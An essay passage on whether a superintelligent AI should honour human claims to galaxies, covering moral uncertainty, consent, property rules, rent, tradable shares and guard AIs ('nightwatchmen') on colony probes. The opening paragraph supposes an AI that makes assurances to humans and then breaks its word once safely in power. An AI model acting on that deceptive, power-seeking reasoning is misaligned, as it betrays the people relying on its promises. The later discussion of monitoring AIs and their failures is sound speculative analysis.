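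Respecting human claims could still have good effects. People who expect to lose everything may sabotage the AI or race to build a rival, and an assurance that they will keep some galaxies might prevent this. If the assurance raised the chance of a successful future from 90% to 91%, a consequentialist could give up about 1.1% of the value of the future in exchange. That is about 220 million galaxies, far more than the preserve. But once the AI was safely in power, by the same reasoning it should take the galaxies back, unless breaking its word had bad effects. People who foresaw this would have little reason to trust the assurance.

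### An AI that isn't sure

A superintelligence might be unsure whether people have rights at all. Suppose it gives 40% credence to a theory that requires it to leave humans ten billion of the twenty billion reachable galaxies, and 60% to hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires it to convert all twenty billion. Both theories let it convert the ten billion galaxies that the first theory doesn't reserve for humans.

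The AI could follow the likelier theory, in which case humans would lose every galaxy, including this one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that this method depends on how we count theories. Suppose the AI divided its 60% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism equally between two versions that disagreed about how to measure pleasure. Each would have 30%, and the rights theory would then be the likeliest. Humans would get ten billion galaxies, even though the disagreement about measuring pleasure has no bearing on their claim.

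Unlike the first method, maximizing expected value takes the stakes into account. Let converting one of the disputed galaxies be worth 1 if utilitarianism is true, and let taking it be a wrong of size *w* if the rights theory is true. The AI should convert the galaxy if

0.6 × 1 > 0.4 × *w*

and this holds whenever *w* is below 1.5. If every galaxy counts equally, humans get all ten billion or none. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, finds this kind of result unintuitive. He describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors global health charities and 40% in one that favors future generations. Under his assumptions, the method sends all of her money to global health.

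Nobody knows how to find *w*. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that some moral theories are easy to compare. A utilitarian who counts only humans and one who also counts animals can agree on the value of a human life and use it as a common unit. Rights and pleasure have no obvious common unit, but a third theory that values both might supply one. In one of their examples, a man doubts whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but knows exactly how he would weigh them if both did. The AI could ask how much pleasure would justify taking a galaxy if pleasure and rights both mattered.

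Whether or not enough pleasure could outweigh a right, an unlikely theory could dominate the decision. If no amount could outweigh it, even a 1% credence in rights would protect every human galaxy. If some finite amount could, the 10³⁶ lives a galaxy could support each century might outweigh the right even at 1% credence in utilitarianism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this problem, known as fanaticism, with a woman who is almost certain that insects feel nothing. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their possible suffering, because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake, or that any reasonable method can avoid it.

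Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also explore a third method, which treats the theories as parties to a negotiation and gives each one bargaining power in proportion to its credence. They use a version of John Nash's formula, which needs a fallback in case the parties don't agree. If the fallback is that nobody gets any galaxies, and each side values galaxies in proportion to their number, humans receive eight billion. If the utilitarian side is guaranteed the ten billion undisputed galaxies, it has less to lose by refusing a deal, and humans receive four billion. No real negotiation is taking place, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed, and they find no uniquely compelling choice of fallback.

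In the second case, their formula is also indifferent between giving humans four billion galaxies and giving them a lottery with a 40% chance of all ten billion and a 60% chance of none. Most people who like the compromise would surely hate the lottery. Lloyd instead proposes giving each theory control over a share of the resources equal to its credence. If the AI divided all twenty billion galaxies this way, the rights theory would control eight billion, which could be left to humans. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar approach.

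Whether moral uncertainty is handled by expected value or by bargaining could change humanity's share of the cosmos by billions of galaxies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected value in 2019, but the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which is better.

How the AI handles moral uncertainty also affects how much say humanity has. Kaczmarek and Lloyd (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, observe that maximizing expected value leaves only one appropriate option unless several tie for best. If the permissibility model decided what is permissible this way, humanity's extrapolated volition would have almost nothing left to choose between, even if the AI thought it quite likely that morality permits a great deal. Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose a modified method that gives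 some weight to theories on which people may favor their own projects.

### Giving up the claim

People can waive many of their rights. A boxer who agrees to a match waives his right not to be punched, so his opponent doesn't wrong him by punching him. Similarly, if Ana agrees to let the AI have her galaxies, it is permitted to convert them.

Under the permissibility model, the AI determines what is permissible before it considers what humanity would prefer. But if Ana can waive her right, what is permissible already depends on what she wants. The AI could avoid this problem by judging whole plans. A plan to ask Ana and convert her galaxies only if she agrees is permissible whatever she answers, but a plan to convert them regardless of her answer is not. The AI could then use humanity's extrapolated volition to choose among the permissible plans.

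A quicker solution would be to treat humanity's extrapolated volition as consent. If humanity would agree to give up most of the galaxies after knowing more and thinking better, the AI might see no need to ask, even though nobody had actually consented.

Hypothetical consent does justify some actions. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would agree if he were awake. Once the victim wakes up, though, the surgeon has to ask him. And if your neighbor would have sold you his car for $10,000, you still can't drive it away and leave the money on his doorstep. What people would say matters much less when you can ask them, and the AI can easily ask Ana.

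The philosopher John Rawls used hypothetical agreement for a different purpose, arguing that principles of justice are correct if people concerned with their own ends would accept them under suitable conditions. Such an agreement might show that a division of the galaxies is fair, but it wouldn't show that Ana has given up her share. Nozick dismisses even tacit consent, which people give implicitly, for example by staying in a country. He writes that it "isn't worth the paper it's not written on". Hypothetical consent seems weaker still, because the person hasn't done anything.

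Extrapolated volition combines what many people would want if they were wiser. If each person has a separate claim, nobody else can waive it for them, however wise the others would become. If the claim belongs to humanity as a group, someone would first need the authority to waive it.

Actual consent has its own weaknesses. Ana might sign away two and a half galaxies for a longer life and a nice house because she can't imagine what else she could do with the galaxies. A superintelligence could probably also persuade almost anyone to agree. Extrapolated volition would be useful as a second check, with the AI accepting Ana's waiver only if she agrees now and would still agree if she understood what she was giving up.

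Bostrom argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. An AI that could wait that long for safety could also take a few years to ask eight billion people whether they would waive the claim, even though Bostrom's figures might seem to leave no time for this.

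Many people might agree to waive their shares, especially if they wanted no more than one galaxy between them, but the rest could still hold a great deal. If 90% of people waived equal individual shares, the other 800 million would keep two billion galaxies. If only one person in a million refused, those who refused would keep 20,000 galaxies in total.

The AI might not need Ana's consent if it fully compensated her. In part of his book, Nozick allows people to cross someone's boundaries without permission as long as they fully compensate the victim. On that view, the AI could take Ana's galaxies if it left her no worse off than if she had kept them, and her right would only be a right to be paid, like Steiner's equal share of the value. But elsewhere Nozick insists that owners have the right to decide what happens to their property, and he admits that letting people pay for violations "embodies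 the use of persons as means".

### Waiving for the unborn

Mira won't be born for a thousand years, so the AI can't ask for her consent. The unconscious patient couldn't be asked either, but hypothetical consent was enough in that case because the surgeon was operating for the patient's own benefit. He couldn't remove a kidney for a stranger just because the patient is generous and would probably have offered it.

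Living people could perhaps act as Mira's trustees. A trustee who manages land for a child may sell it at a good price and invest the money for her, but may not give it to charity, however worthy the cause. By the same standard, living people could exchange future people's galaxies for something that would benefit those future people at least as much, but couldn't donate the galaxies to the hedonium project. Humanity's extrapolated volition would be a poor trustee if it were based only on the wishes of living adults.

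Relying on what future people would agree to is also dangerous because the AI's decisions affect who will be born. It could arrange for a generation that gladly gives its galaxies away. Parents who raised their children to sign over an inheritance would have a similar conflict of interest, and few courts would accept the children's signatures as enough. Future people's agreement would be worth more if the AI had not shaped them to give it. They could decide for themselves after they were born, but only if the AI had not already used the galaxies.

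## Ways a superintelligence could honour the claim

An AI that accepts a human claim to billions of galaxies still has to decide what to do with them before the claimants arrive. Most claimants have no probes, and many haven't been born. The AI could leave the galaxies untouched, hold them in trust and use them in the meantime, divide them into personal shares, or use them and pay everyone rent. How much the AI gives up under each arrangement depends largely on whether it needs permission to take a galaxy or only has to pay for it.

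### Permission or payment

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect what belongs to you. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it has to buy it from you at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they may take it without your consent if they pay a price set by someone else, such as a court. Under a rule of inalienability, you may not sell it. The same house can come under all three rules. A neighbor has to persuade the owner to sell, the state may take the house for a road if it pays, and the owner can't sell while drunk.

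A right against preemption needs a property rule or inalienability, because a liability rule would let the AI take Ana's two and a half galaxies and pay her for them. A liability rule would also need a trustworthy way to set the price. A court can value a house from the sale prices of similar houses, but nobody has ever sold a galaxy, and an AI that set the price itself could set it low.

Calabresi and Melamed argue for liability rules mainly because owners may hold out for too much. They imagine a thousand people who own equal parcels of land that would together make a good park. The residents of a nearby town would pay up to $10,000 a parcel, and each owner values a parcel at $8,000, so a sale could benefit everyone. But any owner can demand most of the gain, so the town may never get its park. The state can solve this by forcing a sale at a fair price.

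Holdouts are a serious problem if humans own the galaxies jointly and each person has a veto. They are a much smaller problem if people own separate shares, because the AI can make hedonium anywhere, so if one owner refuses to sell, it can buy from another. Holdouts are therefore a weak reason to let the AI take individual shares without permission.

### Leaving galaxies alone

Leaving galaxies untouched requires no prices or contracts, but it matters which galaxies the AI leaves. Suppose humans are owed half the galaxies. If the AI left the half furthest from Earth, human probes traveling at 50% of the speed of light would never reach any of them. If it left the nearest half, all of them would stay within reach of a very fast ship for more than three billion years.

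The rules for deep-sea mining offer one way to make such a division fair. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, tends to favor them as a model for space over James Schwartz's proposal that states hold mining rights under a system like the one that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Under the original rules, anyone applying to mine the international seabed had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then chose which half to reserve, mainly for developing countries. Applicants didn't know which half they would keep, so they had a reason to divide the area evenly. An AI could likewise sort the galaxies into two equally valuable groups and let humans choose one.

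If the AI left ten billion galaxies alone, it would give up everything it could have made there. Humans would gain very little until they arrived, and the stars' light would go to waste in the meantime.

### Holding galaxies in trust

As a trustee, the AI could put collectors around Ana's stars, run hedonium on some of their light, and hand over the stars with more than 99.9% of their mass when she arrived. If it did this in ten billion human galaxies, it could get up to as much energy as the matter of ten million galaxies contains. That is far less than it would get by consuming all ten billion, but the holders would lose very little.

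The AI would have to be careful about dismantling planets to make the collectors, since Ana might have liked to live on some of them. It would also have to create only minds whose lives would end naturally before the handover, or move them elsewhere by then, so that she could take possession without killing anyone.

Trustees also normally need permission to profit from property they manage. Ana could give permission in return for part of the proceeds. Mira can't yet, but a trust could still use her galaxies on terms that clearly benefited her, for example by saving part of the proceeds for her. Trusteeship suits future people better than the other arrangements because it can keep something for them without their having to claim it.

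### Rent for everyone

If the AI wants to use a galaxy permanently, it could pay rent. The American economist Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that people should own what they make, but that the value of bare land belongs to the whole community. He wanted to tax that value, but not buildings or other improvements. Unlike Locke, who would give the user a title based on labor, George would charge the user for the site.

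Proposals for lunar land draw on both ideas. A mining company would own its equipment and the ice it extracted, but would pay for the exclusive use of its patch of the Moon. In a report for the Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank, Rebecca Lowe argues that clear property rights could give all of humanity a greater stake in space (described in Future Timeline's *New report argues for ownership of the Moon*, 2022). She suggests dividing the Moon into regions and privatizing it, which the institute believes could help end global poverty.

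Hot Air's *A blueprint for governing Mars* (2016) reports a similar proposal for a "Mars tax" paid to every country and for parks to preserve some land. A cheaper alternative in the same proposal is to count the colonies themselves as a benefit to the species. An AI could abuse this by claiming that every galaxy of hedonium benefits humanity and paying nothing.

It is less clear how much rent a galaxy should bring. George followed the economist David Ricardo, who measured rent by how much more a site yields than the best land still available for free. A crater rim near the Moon's south pole with almost constant sunlight would bring a high rent because such places are rare. But as long as equally good galaxies are still free, the rent on any one of them is zero, so the AI could take billions before it owed anything. Once the free galaxies ran out, it would owe rent on every galaxy it had taken,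 including the first. George's rent would begin at about the point where there is no longer "enough, and as good" left for others.

The rent should apply only to things that people might want to use instead. In *Property Rights in Space*, Friedman sees little reason to treat empty space as property, because nobody has to create it and one person's use rarely interferes with another's. He makes an exception for crowded places such as geosynchronous orbit, where satellites stay above a fixed point on Earth. On this view, the AI could send probes through Ana's galaxy for free but would have to pay rent to use its stars.

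The AI could not send rent back to Earth from about nine tenths of the galaxies it could reach, because they are too far away. It would have to provide the rent for these in advance or from what it produced closer to Earth.

Rent also gives people an income but no say in what happens to the galaxies. Bostrom's plan for a company that would develop advanced AI similarly separates the right to profits from the right to vote, with some shares carrying one vote and others a thousand, though he thinks both rights should ideally be widely distributed. People could instead receive both equal rents and a vote on what the AI may build. But those who want to found their own societies would still need a place to do so.

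### Shares that people can sell

Personal shares give people control as well as income. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026 in which governments delay superintelligence for a decade, ends with people dividing up the universe. The scheme appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the authors moved it out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange.

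In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and may trade them for assets on Earth. Some people buy other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth before advanced AI affects who permanently owns the cosmos. Those who own least are still rich by today's standards, and the authors treat the inequality as a tolerable drawback. The supplement considers a waiting period before people could sell their claims, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.

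One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that many people would sell their claims, or even could, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy them. That depends on the price. The world's total wealth is roughly $500 trillion. If all twenty billion galaxies were worth that much in total, each would cost $25,000, and buying half of them would take half of everything people own. But if most people cared so little about distant galaxies that they would sell one for $100, a small group of billionaires could buy them all for $2 trillion.

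A reply on LessWrong compares the scheme to the privatization of Russia's state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The warning is fair, but people in the scenario would be under much less pressure to sell. According to Astral Codex Ten, everyone in the scenario's 2035 receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year after adjusting for falling prices. The greater danger is that people would sell because they didn't yet know what they could use a galaxy for.

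Inequality could also grow after the first sales. *Dos Capital* sets out an argument that if property claims last forever and have no upper limit, those who invest best will eventually own nearly everything, including galaxies. This wouldn't necessarily violate Ana's claim, since she agreed to sell. It would be worse for Mira, who could be born into a universe where every galaxy already had an owner.

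Another objection is that many people would use their galaxies badly. The commenter who doubted that people could sell was also reluctant to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Others noted that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and argued that tolerance has worked better than religious war. Wei Dai asked what would stop people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed forever. One reply suggested forbidding permanent commitments unless people had some understanding of what they were giving up.

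An AI could enforce a ban on torture without violating anyone's claim, because owning a place has never included a right to torture the people in it. An owner's plan to fill a galaxy with monasteries would be a much weaker reason to take it away.

### Shares that people can't sell

The LessWrong reply, which argues that more galaxies mean a longer life, proposes making the shares inalienable. People could not sell their galaxies, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Laws already forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, most countries ban organ sales, and Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits.

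A ban would also prevent trades that benefit both sides. Suppose Ana wants to stay near Earth, while Ben wants to found his own society in a distant galaxy. She might gladly exchange her remote galaxies for his nearby stars. The reply acknowledges this objection but predicts that almost everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. Sending output home would work for at most the nearest tenth of the galaxies.

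The same limit suggests a compromise in which people could sell only the galaxies too distant to bring fuel home from. If eight billion people divided the reachable universe equally, each would have about a quarter of a galaxy close enough to bring fuel home from, and two and a quarter galaxies farther away. Everyone who stayed home would keep the energy that could prolong their life, and about 90% of each share could still be traded. A few people might regret selling galaxies they later wanted to move to, so a waiting period would still be useful.

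Another proposal is to divide the resources of space in stages. The *AI 2040* supplement considers releasing 10% immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The LessWrong reply would distribute the first thousand light-years now and assign each further shell of the same thickness through some later competition or civic process. The supplement's first release would be far larger. A tenth of the reachable universe is two billion galaxies, whereas only about ten million stars lie within a thousand light-years, or one for every 800 people.

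Later rounds would leave something for Mira and give people a chance to correct mistakes. Little would be lost by waiting for them, because galaxies pass out of reach so slowly. But people who did well in the first round could use their gains to do better in the next, and anyone who could copy themselves might try to collect extra shares. The reply suggests adjusting later rounds for what people already have and counting copies as one person.

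The epilogue also sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. According to the LessWrong reply, people could easily game such a test. If the galaxies already belong to everyone equally, the reward also raises a problem of fairness, because it would take two billion of them from people who may not have agreed to it.

The supplement acknowledges that people who expected a division based on wealth or bargaining power might spend the transition to advanced AI competing for position instead of reducing its risks. Announcing equal shares early would remove much of this incentive, because nobody could increase their share by becoming richer or more powerful.

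### A guard on every probe

None of these arrangements protects Ana if someone else can take her galaxy. A permissible AI wouldn't, but other people or AIs might, and the news could take millions of years to reach anyone willing to help. The *AI 2040* supplement briefly suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligence to stop the new colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The name comes from Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack.

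Each nightwatchman would remain the most powerful agent in its colony. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and allow probes to leave only with a copy of itself aboard. If Ben's colony tried to launch probes toward Ana's galaxy, its nightwatchman would stop the launch. It would also prevent colonists from creating suffering on an enormous scale or triggering a disaster that could spread through the universe. Otherwise, people could govern themselves as they liked.

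Forethought wants every inhabited star system to have a guard so reliable that probably none would ever fail. If there were twenty billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and one guard per star, even a one-in-a-billion chance of each guard failing would mean about two trillion failures. That would be unacceptable if a single failure could destroy everything. Guards that only protect property can be less reliable, since a rogue colony that seized one galaxy would still face the guards in the next.

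If every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could disable all of them or turn them against the people they were guarding. Using different designs would limit the damage but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. Relying on one design would carry a 1% chance of losing everything, while using ten would carry nearly a 10% chance of losing something, but usually only about a tenth of the total. Several designs seem clearly better for protecting people's galaxies, though a single design might be safer for preventing a disaster that would spread everywhere.

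Forethought also worries about locking in bad rules. If the code is too strict or too hard to change, it could block moral progress, but if it is too easy to change, people could get around it. Forethought suggests that a vote could add new prohibitions, which every nightwatchman would then enforce. Voting would be risky for Ana, because a majority could also vote to reduce her claim. The basic shares would therefore need stronger protection than the other rules, which would make any mistake in the original division harder to correct.

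The nightwatchmen would have to monitor people closely enough to detect forbidden probes and weapons, which some people would consider an unacceptable loss of freedom or privacy. Forethought hopes that advanced AI could do this monitoring without enforcing anything beyond the narrow code, and would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies. By then nobody could steal someone else's galaxy, although people inside a galaxy would lose their protection from one another.

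### Early rules and late decisions

A guard helps only if it travels with the first probes or ahead of them, so someone has to make the basic rules early. The philosopher William MacAskill gives another reason to act early in *How to make the future better* (2025). A country or company that seized the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority. He mentions a possible billionfold increase in energy, which would still be less than one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output. Whoever had that much power could probably also decide what happened to the galaxies.

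MacAskill also wants to delay decisions about space governance to keep options open. The two recommendations are compatible if the early rule only prevents anyone from seizing resources, and people decide later how to divide them. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he suggests making new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. His example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join.

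This would work for galaxies as long as nobody had converted them yet. The AI could even send guards immediately and decide who gets each galaxy while the guards were traveling, so it wouldn't have to rush the decision. A probe traveling at 99% of the speed of light would take about 1.01 billion years to cover a billion light-years. If we ignore the expansion of space, a radio message containing the decision could be sent ten million years after launch and still arrive before the probe.

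### Trade between people and the impartial good

Once people have secure shares, they can trade with an AI that wants to use galaxies for the impartial good. Suppose humans and the AI each start with a random half of the reachable universe. Each has a billion galaxies near enough to send fuel home and nine billion that are too far away. The AI cares only about the number of galaxies, while humans value a far one at 1% of a near one. The result depends on whether they trade, and on who makes the offer:

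| Arrangement | Galaxies for humans | Value to humans, in near galaxies | Galaxies for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 billion near, 9 billion far | 1.09 billion | 10 billion |
| Humans swap all their far galaxies for the AI's near ones | 2 billion near | 2 billion | 18 billion |
| The AI divides all the galaxies into two groups and humans choose one | 1.1 billion near | 1.1 billion | 18.9 billion |
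| Humans divide them and the AI chooses | 2 billion near, almost 8 billion far | About 2.08 billion | Just over 10 billion |

The swap leaves both sides at least 80% better off, even though humans keep only a tenth of the universe instead of the half they started with. A large claim is therefore compatible with using most galaxies for hedonium, if people prefer what they get in exchange.

The swap would be impossible if the AI had to leave the human galaxies untouched or if nobody could sell their shares. A liability rule could produce the same division without anyone's consent, but people who valued distant galaxies more than most would lose out. If the AI needed consent, those people could keep their shares, and anyone who cared enough about the hedonium project could give theirs to it.

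Humans would still need some protection when bargaining with the AI. If the AI proposes how to divide the galaxies, it can work out the least humans will accept and keep nearly all the gains from trade, whereas humans get most of the gains if they propose the division. The rules of the negotiation could therefore matter almost as much as the size of the original claim. Letting people make the first offer or bargain as a group would help them keep more of the gains.

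The AI would also need to be able to own what it receives under the deal. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that they can gain from trading with humans over a long period. It argues that without these rights, humans and AIs will be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other even though both would prefer peace. A permissible AI wouldn't need an incentive to keep the peace, but people might want assurance that other AIs had one.

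Agreements to provide services at a distance would be hard to enforce. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to run some hedonium if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium might look like one running copies of Earl, and Earl could keep his promise for two million years before learning that Andy had broken his. A nightwatchman in each place could inspect the computers and enforce the deal. Exchanging galaxies would require much less supervision, because afterward each side would only have to stay out of the other's galaxies.
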